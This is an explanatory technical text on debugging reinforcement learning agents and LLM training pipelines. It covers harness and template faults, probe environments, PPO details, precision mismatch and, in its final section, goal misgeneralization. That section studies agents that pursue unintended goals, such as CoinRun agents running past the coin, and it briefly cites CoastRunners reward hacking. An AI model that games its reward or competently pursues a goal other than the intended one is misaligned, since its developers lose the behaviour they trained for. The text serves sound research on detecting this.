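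After someone moves the bowl, the robot reaches without hesitation for the wrong place, which again looks like goal misgeneralization. The robot may have learned to reach for a spot beside the bowl, or it may still be aiming for the cup and using the bowl to locate it. Either could produce the same behaviour. If hiding the bowl and retraining the robot fixes the problem, treating it as an input fault is at least practical, even if the robot's goal remains unclear.

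Trying every set of inputs would be slow, since n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. de Haan and colleagues instead trained one network with random inputs switched off, so that it could act on any subset. They then ran it with different subsets and used the returns to estimate which inputs helped.

### What a language model receives

A language-model agent usually works inside a harness, software that manages its tools, context and control flow. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model observes only the prompt the harness builds for each call. Mistakes in building that prompt are therefore observation faults, and they can make a capable model look incompetent.

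The chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model reads, can introduce mistakes. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a program for serving language models. Only 218 of more than 1,200 expected tool calls succeeded. vLLM had silently discarded a setting, so the prompt ended straight after the user's message, without the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model often continued the conversation as plain text. In other prompts, an empty message appeared as a fragment of program code.

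The engineer found the first problem by building the prompt separately and sending it directly to the model, which removed most of the failures. After the fixes, about 1,000 calls succeeded, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. Some of the original failures instead occurred because vLLM's parser rejected tool calls with unexpected ID formats. This is an environment fault because it concerns how actions are handled. Kimi K3, a later model, replaces the text template with a program that builds the prompt's tokens directly, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026).

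Lost context is harder to notice because each prompt still looks normal. In March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made Claude Code clear the reasoning again on every later turn, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The change had passed code reviews and automated tests, and finding the cause took over a week because the bug affected only sessions that had been idle.

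Losing earlier reasoning lowers an agent's scores much more on some tasks than on others. MiniMax (2025) found that some software using its M2 model failed to pass earlier reasoning back to the model. Keeping the reasoning raised M2's score from 64 to 87 on the tool-use benchmark τ² and from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 67.2 to 69.4, so a team that tested only on that benchmark could easily have missed the fault.

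Truncated text can also make different states look the same to the agent. If a harness shows the model only the first 200 lines of a test log and the error is on line 350, different bugs produce the same observation. Parsers can also lose part of the model's output. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two coding models, describes parsers that assumed the output would arrive one token at a time. When several tokens arrived together, these parsers could drop whatever followed the end of a block.

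The model and the trainer can represent the same text with different tokens. In an example from He and colleagues, the model generates "having" as "h" and "aving", but converting the text back into tokens gives "hav" and "ing". Templates and tool-call handlers can also change the text itself. For example, Qwen's template sometimes removes an earlier marker for the model's reasoning. In either case, the trainer updates the model on a sequence the model never generated. By the criteria used here, this is an optimizer fault if the model received the right prompt and only the training record is wrong.

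*Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, explains that the importance ratio drifts away from 1 when the token IDs the trainer receives differ from those the model produced. This ratio, ρ in PPO, should equal 1 for every token before the first update on a batch. If it drifts, comparing the two sets of token IDs is a better first step than adjusting the learning rate or the clipping range.

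Converting an agent's answers to text and back to tokens is probably not enough on its own to ruin a run. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, found that this changed at most 0.08% of the tokens in real answers. When they split about one token in 25 in a small model's answers without changing the text, the update moved 0.556 times as far as it would have with a different batch. They also trained on answers with a tenth of the tokens split. Runs trained on unsplit answers finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs, but the 95% interval for the average difference in accuracy included zero.

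The Laguna report warns that a small difference between the training and deployment templates, such as a missing newline or trailing space, can significantly degrade a model after deployment. The training system it describes therefore rebuilds the conversation with the deployment template after every step and stops if the result differs from the stored text.

### Testing the inputs

The most direct test is for a person to play the task through the agent's own inputs, with the same resolution and no more memory than the agent has. If the person can't complete the task, the agent probably can't either. If the person succeeds, the inputs contain enough information, but their scale may still be wrong, since image viewers often adjust brightness automatically and can hide the error. Printing the minimum, maximum and mean of each input checks the scale. For a language model, the equivalent test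 is to read the final prompt and, for the subtlest faults, the token IDs.

When the observation is a long list of numbers, a small supervised model can take the player's place. The team records a few thousand observations with their true states and trains the model to predict something the agent needs, such as the position of the large treasure. If the treasure looks like floor and could be on any of 15 squares, the model will be right about 7% of the time. The team also trains it to predict something plainly visible, such as the agent's own position. If it fails at that too, the model may be too weak for the test to be informative.

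To find out which inputs a trained agent uses, a tester can replace one channel with values from other episodes. Shuffled values stay realistic, while a blank channel may confuse the agent because it is unfamiliar. If the return doesn't change, the agent is ignoring that channel. If the return falls, the agent relies on the channel, but this doesn't show that it should. The driver that watches the brake light, for example, would also change its behaviour without the light. To show that a channel does harm, the tester has to remove it and retrain the agent.

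If an agent begins to fail after deployment, the team can run the same raw states through the training and deployment code and check that the results match exactly. Comparing the average inputs in two logs is less reliable, because a hot summer can change the averages even when nothing is broken. Neither comparison can reveal a faulty thermometer if both programs pass on its reading unchanged.

### Why a flat curve isn't enough

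In the two-room game, an agent that can't tell the rooms apart has a learning curve that stays flat at 0.5. An agent that can see the mark on the wall can have the same curve because of a fault in the optimizer. If it never explores and starts out rating the right-hand door below zero, it goes left in both rooms, because even a reward of zero is higher than that rating.

A script that uses only the agent's observations can separate the two cases, because it scores 0.5 when the rooms look alike and 1 when the mark is visible. A script that reads the true state scores 1 either way. If the observation-only script is too hard to write, the team can add the true state to the agent's input and retrain. If the score stays at 0.5, the fault is probably in the learning code.

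A higher score is more ambiguous, because the observation may have lacked information or a room number may just be easier to learn from than a picture. If a small supervised model can read the mark from the picture, the picture contained the information, and the next things to check are the input's scale and the learning code.

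## Checking the learning algorithm and its code

When a script that uses only the agent's observations gets far more reward than the trained agent, the agent had the information it needed and training failed to use it. Either the learning code has a bug, or the code is correct and the failure comes from a known weakness of deep reinforcement learning. It makes sense to rule out bugs first, because the tests take minutes and results from buggy code don't show how well the algorithm works.

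### Five tiny environments

A probe environment is a tiny environment with a known correct answer, designed so that an agent's failure in it points to one part of the learning code. The researcher Andy Jones proposed a sequence of five in a blog post, and the software library AgileRL has versions of all five. Its *Debugging Reinforcement Learning* explains what each one tests, and its *Probe Environments* gives the correct values.

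| Probe | What happens | Correct answer | Where to look after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | One observation, one action and a reward of 1, then the episode ends | A value of 1 | The value network's loss |
| Reward depends on the observation | One observation brings −1, the other +1 | Values of −1 and +1 | How the value network learns from its input |
| Delayed reward | Two steps, with a reward of 1 after the second | Values of 0.99 and 1 | Discounting |
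| Reward depends on the action | One observation and two actions, worth −1 and +1 | Always the second action | The policy's loss or update |
| Reward depends on both | Two observations, each with a different right action | The right action for each | The algorithm as a whole, batching or settings |

Each probe adds something to the ones before it, so the first failure is the informative one. The wrong answer often identifies the bug. In the delayed-reward probe, values of 1 and 1 mean the code never applies the discount, while 0 and 1 mean it treats every step as the end of an episode. If the code ignores the end-of-episode flag, the value in the first probe climbs towards 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. The agent in the three-square corridor behaved perfectly despite this same bug, so watching its behaviour would not have revealed it.

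Failure on a probe points to the optimizer because the developer knows everything else about the probe, which has no wrapper that could damage the observation and no loophole in the reward. Passing is weaker evidence that the optimizer works, because the runs are short. AgileRL's example trains DQN for 1,000 steps on four of the probes and 3,000 on the delayed-reward probe, so an agent whose replay buffer corrupts its data after a million entries would pass all five.

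### Probes for language models

AgileRL also has four probes for language models, in which observations and actions are text. Its *LLM Probe Environments* lists their default settings. In the first probe, the prompt is always "11" and the right answer is always "3". If a model can't learn this, there is probably a fault in the basic connections between text generation, reward and update.

In the second probe, the prompt is a digit from 1 to 3 and the answer is the next digit, with 1 following 3. If the digits are equally common, a model that ignores the prompt and always writes the same digit is right a third of the time. The reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the model's average reward stays near −0.33. The third probe gives two digits, and the answer depends on their sum.

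The fourth takes several turns. The model moves left or right along a row of four positions, but the target appears only in the first observation, so the model can't succeed reliably if the software drops earlier turns. Each intermediate step gives a reward of -0.1 and reaching the target gives 1, so a model that starts three steps away can get at most 0.8.

The first three probes give a positive reward if the right digit appears anywhere in the text, so a model that always writes "123" gets the full reward regardless of the prompt. Some of AgileRL's scripts count exact matches instead, and a gap between the two scores would reveal this behavior.

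A larger test uses real problems. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a small reasoning model answer each problem in a mathematics dataset 40 times, and kept the 1,460 problems that it got right between 20% and 80% of the time. The model can already solve each of these some of the time, so a sound algorithm should train it to get close to 100% of them right. Qi and colleagues suggest a pass mark of about 95%. On an ordinary dataset, a model might get stuck at 70% just because the remaining problems are too hard for it.

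### Details that change PPO's results

Code can pass every probe and still do badly because it lacks details that the published description of the algorithm barely covers. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine such details in the standard PPO code, including scaling the rewards, drawing the networks' initial weights in a particular way and lowering the learning rate during training.

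Engstrom and colleagues compared PPO with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older algorithm that directly limits how far each update can move the policy. They tested each algorithm with and without extra details of this kind, and averaged each return over at least 80 trained agents.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
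| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On the three simulated robots, adding the details changed the average by up to 557, 421 and 444 points, while switching algorithms changed it by at most 242, 99 and 224. So a team that sees an improvement after replacing its own PPO with someone else's TRPO can't conclude that PPO was the problem.

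Engstrom and colleagues also removed PPO's clipping and searched for the details that worked best without it. These agents averaged 2,867, 2,371 and 831, more than PPO with clipping but without the details. Removing clipping had severely hurt performance in Schulman and colleagues' experiments. The search probably explains much of the difference between the two results, though the tasks also differed. Clipping may still have helped on Walker2d, where the 95% intervals for full PPO and the unclipped version don't overlap.

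*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a study of 250,000 agents in which observation normalization, weight initialization and the learning-rate schedule explained most of the variation. It also cites a list of 37 details needed to reproduce PPO's results on Atari games.

Copying a whole list of implementation details carries some risk, because some of them change more than the optimizer. For example, standard PPO code often clips rewards at 5 or 10, which can cause a reward fault, as clipping at 1 did in the treasure game. A better test is to run a trusted implementation on the team's own environment. If it learns, the team can change its own code to match the trusted version, one detail at a time, until its own agent learns too.

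Some mistakes in PPO are visible in its probability ratio. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises storing the probabilities from the policy that generated the data, because the ratio must compare the new policy with that one. If the code recomputes them with the updated network, the ratio is always 1 and the clipping has no effect. After a few updates on the same batch, the ratios should have moved away from 1.

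### Overestimated values

Even correct Q-learning code tends to overestimate values, because its target uses the highest estimate among the next actions. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. In three cases out of four, at least one estimate is +1, so the average maximum is

¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.5.

Q-learning can overestimate values because it takes the maximum over noisy estimates. Suppose two actions have the same true value, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the maximum is too high by 0.5 on average. With four actions, the error rises to 0.875. Bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier states. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99 and two such actions with fresh errors in every state, the total bias b satisfies b = 0.99(b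 + 0.5), which gives 49.5. In practice, estimates usually improve with experience and the bias is smaller.

Overestimation does harm when it inflates the values of some actions, often the rarely tried ones, more than others. An equal overestimate for every action is harmless because it leaves their ranking unchanged. A developer can measure the bias by comparing the value predicted at the start of an episode with the discounted return the agent then collects. In the treasure game, no policy can earn more than 9.70, so a prediction of 14 must be an overestimate.

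Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to choose the next action and another to evaluate it. In the example with two actions, the second estimate of the chosen action is as likely to be −1 as +1, so the bias disappears. If double Q-learning lowers the predictions and the agent also does better, overestimation was the fault. If only the predictions change, the agent's poor performance has another cause.

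### Values that grow without limit

Bootstrapping can also make a network's values diverge. Take a network with a single weight w that gives one state the value w and the next state the value 2w. All rewards are zero, so w should be zero too. If training updates only the first state, its target is 0.99 × 2w, and with a step size of 0.1 each update changes w to

w + 0.1 × (1.98w − w) = 1.098w.

After 100 updates, w is about 11,500 times its starting value. Raising the first state's value also raises the second's, which raises the target again. DQN's frozen copy would only slow this growth, since w could still nearly double each time the code refreshed the copy.

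Training on the second state as well solves the problem. If the episode ends there, the target is zero and each update on that state multiplies w by 0.6, which more than cancels the growth. The danger is therefore greatest when the training data leave out states the current policy would visit, as old data in a replay buffer may.

The clearest sign that value estimates are diverging is an estimate that no sequence of rewards could produce. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, for example, no return can exceed 100 in absolute value. A developer can confirm that bootstrapping is the cause by replacing the bootstrapped targets with the actual returns of complete episodes and seeing the values settle.

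### Missing exploration

If the reward requires ten correct moves in a row and there are four choices each time, an agent acting at random succeeds about once in a million episodes.

The most direct sign of whether the agent explored enough is how often it reached the reward during training. Another is the policy's entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over its actions. With four actions, entropy is 1.39 if they are equally likely and 0 if the agent always takes the same one. PyTorch advises checking whether entropy settles too quickly or too slowly, or changes drastically.

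Making the agent's actions more random can help it explore, but may not be enough on a long task. A sharper test for Q-learning is to add some successful scripted episodes to the replay buffer. If the agent then learns, the update works and the problem was exploration. If it still fails, the update itself needs attention. PPO learns only from its own recent actions, so for PPO it is easier to start some episodes next to the reward.

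### Networks that stop learning

Some agents learn well at first and then can't adapt to anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. One cause is dead units, which output 0 for every input they receive. A common type of unit in a neural network outputs max(0, wx + b). If a large update leaves it with w = 1 and b = −2 while its input x stays between 0 and 1, its output is always 0. The gradients for w and b are then 0 too, so gradient updates can't change them. Reinforcement learning makes this problem more likely because the data and targets keep changing as the policy improves.

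A trained network has lost plasticity if it learns an unfamiliar prediction task much more slowly than a new network does. A developer can test for this by training a copy of the network and a new one on the same task. Counting dead units, which output zero for every observation in a large batch, is less informative because they aren't the only cause of plasticity loss.

The remedy is to reset the dead units or the last layers while keeping the stored experience. The return will usually drop at first. If it then rises above the old plateau, the network was limiting performance. Levelling off at the same plateau suggests a different cause.

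### Entropy, repetition and length in language models

A language model's entropy, averaged over tokens, often falls quickly during reinforcement learning. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.056. Some decline is healthy, since a model that has learned the answer should give it more probability. Entropy collapse is a fall so large that the model stops sampling alternatives.

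Under GRPO, the collapse also removes the learning signal. If a model gives the same final answer 99% of the time, about 85% of its groups of 16 samples contain only that answer. The advantages in such a group are all zero, so training on it doesn't correct the answer if it is wrong.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, counters this by raising PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. But this may not work if the code has numerical problems. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with DAPO on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, and entropy collapsed. Entropy rose instead after a switch to a more precise number format and a fix to how the code rounded log-probabilities.

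*RAGEN* (2025), a study of language-model agents that act over several turns, describes a related collapse it calls the "Echo Trap". The agents' reasoning was varied at first, but they later repeated stock phrases that had earned reward. The rewards for different attempts at the same task became more alike and entropy fell, and then the gradients spiked. Training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards delayed or prevented the collapse.

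GRPO also has a bias towards long wrong answers, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) analyses. The original version of GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.00058 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Dividing by length therefore penalizes long mistakes less per token than short ones. Among right answers, it favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger positive push.

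Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards adds a second bias. The standard deviation is 0.5 when 8 of 16 answers are right and 0.24 when only one is, so the division about doubles the harder question's weight relative to the easier one. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions.

When this bias is present, wrong answers grow longer while right ones don't. If the wrong answers stop growing after the correction and accuracy doesn't drop, the bias was the cause. The correction needs testing too, since Qi and colleagues found a bug in a popular framework's implementation of it.

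### Two programs with the same weights

Most large systems generate answers with one program, the sampler, and compute updates with another, the trainer. Even with identical weights, the two programs round intermediate results differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

Suppose the next token can be A or B. The trainer gives A a probability of 0.50, but the sampler gives it 0.51. Both tokens lead to equally good answers, with an advantage of +1, so the update should favour neither. The gradient for A's score is 1 − 0.50 when the sampler writes A and −0.50 when it writes B. The average is

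0.51 × 0.50 − 0.49 × 0.50 = 0.01,

so training makes A more likely for no good reason. Importance sampling corrects this by multiplying each term by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. The ratios here are 0.50 ÷ 0.51 = 0.98 and 0.50 ÷ 0.49 = 1.02, and with them the average is zero.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this error moves the trainer towards the sampler when the advantage is positive and away from it when the advantage is negative. GRPO makes the advantages for each prompt average zero, but the advantage at a particular point in an answer can still be positive or negative.

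Small differences also add up over long answers. *Relax* (2026), which describes a training system, measured an average gap of 0.0122 between the two log-probabilities with the BF16 number format and 0.0016 with FP16. If all the gaps in a 1,000-token answer had the same sign, the ratio for the whole answer would be e^12.2, about 200,000, with BF16 and about 5 with FP16. Real gaps partly cancel, so the typical ratio is much closer to 1.

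BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision and fewer for range. The next number above 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. On the 1,460 solvable problems, Qi and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO with BF16 peaked at 73% in one framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Training with FP16 reached 99%.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that a mismatch between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities can ruin a run by itself. It introduces a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. With an ordinary sampler, a 30-billion-parameter model's training reward reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. With the exact sampler, it reached 0.753. In other runs, estimates of how far the policy had moved looked normal for about 700 steps even though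 the reward was already falling, so normal estimates don't rule out a mismatch.

### How far precision explains the collapses

Switching to FP16 does not always prevent collapse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Precision* that changing the number format did not prevent it in their experiments. Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small, which suggests that the mismatch depends on how training changes the weights as well as on rounding. The average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, before one model collapsed around step 300. They propose lowering the learning rate after such a surge.

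A mismatch doesn't always do visible harm. In *Relax*, FP16 sped up early learning, but the final rewards with the two formats differed by less than 0.03.

The average size of the mismatch may be a poor guide to whether training will collapse. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, ran the sampler and the trainer in two execution modes that round at different points. Training was stable when the modes matched and collapsed when they didn't. Ke and colleagues then changed where the trainer rounds in the part of the model that handles token positions. This prevented collapse in all four models tested, even though it reduced the measured mismatch in one of them by only 3.4%.

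Another kind of mismatch comes from stale weights. Li and colleagues separate the two by also computing each token's probability with the trainer's software and the sampler's weights:

log(trainer ÷ sampler) = log(trainer now ÷ trainer with the sampler's weights) + log(trainer with the sampler's weights ÷ sampler)

The first term is the policy lag, which grows as training continues, and the second is the numerical discrepancy, which stays roughly constant. They need different corrections. Score centering subtracts the average update under the sampler at each point in the text. With a low-precision sampler, it matched the 46.5% test accuracy of training without a mismatch. With a sampler whose weights were up to 40 steps old, it reached only 12.2%, and adding importance sampling raised this to 32.0%.

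Importance sampling works poorly when a few tokens get most of the weight. The effective sample size, as a share of n tokens with ratios ρ, is (Σρ)² ÷ (nΣρ²). This share is 1 for four tokens with ratios of 1, but 0.29 if the ratios are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7. In one model, importance sampling began to fail at step 11, when the share fell below one half. Li and colleagues recommend updating the sampler to the current model weights at that point.

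Rounding can leave the sampler with outdated weights even when it has just received a new copy. The trainer usually keeps its weights in higher precision and sends the sampler a copy in BF16. Near 0.02, BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that moves by 0.000001 per step needs about 60 steps in the same direction before the copy changes. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found that only 0.4% to 0.5% of the copied weights changed per step in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and that the sampler was effectively 50 to 150 steps behind.

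The usual ratio check misses this lag because the trainer also rounds its weights before computing probabilities. In Gao and Gao's runs, the visible gap in log-probability stayed near 0.01 per token, while the gap between the precise weights and the copy grew to between 0.10 and 0.45. Lowering the learning rate, which Zhang and colleagues recommend, makes the lag worse because even fewer weight changes survive the rounding.

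Gao and Gao instead round each weight up or down at random, so that the rounded copy matches the original on average, and compute the loss on that copy. In 25 pairs of runs, their method finished ahead in 18, tied in six and finished behind in one, with an average gain of 6.1 percentage points. Performance still collapsed near the end of one of four runs on a set of logic puzzles.

### Signs that other faults share

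Tools such as RLExplorer and DRLinter can look for some optimizer faults automatically, but several of the signs have other possible causes.

| Sign | What else can cause it | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails a probe environment | Nothing, if the probe is correct | |
| Trainer and sampler disagree on the same tokens with the same weights | Nothing outside the training software | |
| Values exceed any possible return | An environment that never signals the end of an episode | Print the ending flags |
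| The return stays flat | Any of the other faults in training | Run a script that uses only the agent's observations |
| Entropy falls early | Missing information, or a reward that favours one simple action | Inspect the input and compare returns with a script |
| Every answer in a group earns the same reward | A sandbox or grader that treats all answers alike | Submit a correct and an incorrect answer |
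| Answers grow longer | A grader that prefers long answers, or a higher token limit | Compare right and wrong answers, and pad some without changing their content |
| Gradients spike | Invalid or badly scaled observations | Print the range of the inputs at that step |

The point at which a run starts to fail is another clue to the cause. A sandbox that fails every program removes the learning signal from the first step, while entropy collapse, loss of plasticity and numerical mismatch often spoil a run that was going well. A late decline can also have causes outside the optimizer, since agents that survive longer may start to reach a badly handled time limit, and more skilled ones may discover a simulator bug. If the team saved a copy of the agent before the decline, it can test a suspected fault by restarting from that copy twice, once unchanged and once with only that fault corrected.

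## Checking whether the agent learned the wrong goal

An agent can earn a near-optimal return in training, with nothing wrong in its environment, reward, observations or learning code, and still do the wrong thing when its situation changes. Either it has lost its competence, or it is competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

These failures need different fixes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world works and one of what brings reward. If the agent fails because its world model is poor, improving that model should help. But if its reward model is biased, improving the world model may make things worse, because the agent will plan more skilfully towards the wrong goal.

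### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues' definition of learning the wrong goal requires both low reward and behaviour that looks goal-directed. They tested their formula for the probability that a walker is pursuing a goal on paths through a 20 × 20 grid, which they generated by rule instead of training an agent. The formula gave 0.9999 for paths that led straight to the square where the goal used to be, and 0.067 for paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorized route. Paths straight to the goal's new position also got 0.9999, so a high probability only rules out a capability failure, and low reward is needed to show that the goal is wrong.

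Goal misgeneralization also differs from a reward fault in that the unwanted behavior gets low reward. An agent that runs past the coin it was trained to collect gets no reward for doing so. The boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners had a faulty reward function, and it outscored human players.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this failure for any learning system, including ones trained without a reward. A model has misgeneralized its goal if, in a new situation, it is capable of the intended task but does some other task instead. "Capable" means that the model would need only a little tuning to do the intended task well, compared with learning it from scratch. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal. The paper distinguishes this failure from a reward fault by checking the training feedback, which in goal misgeneralization is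 correct but fits more than one goal.

The condition about capability changes how some failures are classified. Suppose a coin sits on a ledge higher than any the agent had to reach in training, and the agent runs to the end of the level instead. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralization, because the agent acts purposefully but gets no reward. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure if the agent would need long training to reach the ledge. A team can test this by briefly training the agent and an untrained one on such levels. If the original agent soon collects the coin and the other doesn't, the original agent already had most of the skill.

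One agent that Shah and colleagues describe shows both kinds of failure. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, and it learned to follow a partner bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, its behaviour showed that it had learned the wrong goal. It moved around obstacles as well as before, but it kept following the partner and incurring penalties. It scored far below a random policy, even though it could observe its own rewards and training had never directly rewarded following.

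### CoinRun

The standard experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin. This happened with every seed they tried.

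Langosco and colleagues counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it reached the end but missed the coin. Since a running agent sometimes hits a coin by accident, they also measured how often it would have missed an invisible one. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed the visible coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have attracted them slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the average reward over 1,000 episodes, which suggests that their agent collected coins only by accident.

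When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, most of the goal misgeneralization disappeared, and larger percentages reduced it further. Suppose the coin is worth a reward of 10, and an agent that always runs to the end misses 60% of the randomly placed coins. It loses an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.12 per level, or about 1% of its return. That loss would be hard to notice on a learning curve, but it can be enough for training to correct the goal.

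The coin doesn't need to appear everywhere during training, either. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin at random positions in the last 20% of each level, and the agent then collected coins anywhere in the level.

### Mazes, keys and chests

More variety in training doesn't always help this quickly. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, gradually enlarging the region. The agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This is probably because an agent that heads for the corner ends up near the cheese anyway when the region is small, so pursuing the wrong goal loses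 little reward.

A second maze experiment had no favoured position. The agent learned to reach a yellow line, and was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line lay on the only route to the gem. This is a failure if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow objects. The training data can't show which goal was intended, because the lines and the yellow objects were the same objects.

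In the last experiment, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned rewards.

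### Why the training data can't reveal the goal

In CoinRun's training levels, getting the coin and reaching the end both earn a reward of 10 every time. The algorithm learns only from rewards, so training longer on those levels or using a better optimizer can't favour one goal over the other.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates someone's reward function from their behaviour, has the same problem. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. Alice's true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant learns +1 for cost, −5 for stops and +2 for night flights, as if Alice liked expensive night flights. The table adds an invented third trip to the two in their example.

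| Trip | Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Non-stop, night, cost 7 (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| First | One stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| First | One stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Second | Non-stop, night, cost 8 (Alice's choice) | −11 | 10 |
| Second | One stop, night, cost 5 | −13 | 2 |
| Second | One stop, day, cost 7 | −12 | 2 |
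| New | Non-stop, day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| New | Non-stop, night, cost 8 | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights give the flight Alice prefers on the first two trips, so the assistant has a perfect record until the new trip, when it books the flight she would like less. In her past choices, Alice always accepted a higher cost or a flight in the dark to avoid a stop. No past trip offered two non-stop flights, which would have shown how she feels about cost and darkness when stops don't matter.

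An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the training data contain some evidence against that goal. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned a reward of 1 for each apple, lost 1 whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. In training, episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were nearly always around. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Apples had earned it reward in training and shields never had, but preferring shields had rarely been a mistake. Its behaviour fell between "always prefer shields" and the intended goal, so it may not have clearly learned either one. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

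### Situations where the goals disagree

The main test is to list the goals that would explain the agent's success in training, build a situation in which they would lead to different behaviour, and watch what the agent does. CoinRun has at least three candidate goals.

| Level | Get the coin | Reach the end wall | Keep moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end wall, as in training | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
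| Coin somewhere else | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
| Coin somewhere else, and an end wall the agent can walk through | Goes to the coin | Stays at the wall | Walks through the wall |

Moving the coin can rule out the coin as the agent's goal, but it can't distinguish between reaching the wall and moving right. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall passable. The agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to keep moving right.

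Langosco and colleagues also tested PPO's critic, the network that predicts the return, on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the agent could pass through the wall, the prediction peaked just before the agent reached it and fell afterwards, but the agent kept moving right. The critic had learned to associate the wall with high return, so someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly concluded that it was to reach the wall rather than to move right. Evidence from a network's internals can suggest candidate goals, but they still have to be confirmed by the agent's behaviour.

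The test's weakness is that someone must first think of the rival goal. A developer who never suspected that the wall mattered would not have built a passable one. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, and that a learned goal may depend on any of them. In their example, an assistant that schedules Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic learns to book restaurants instead of learning to arrange whatever she prefers.

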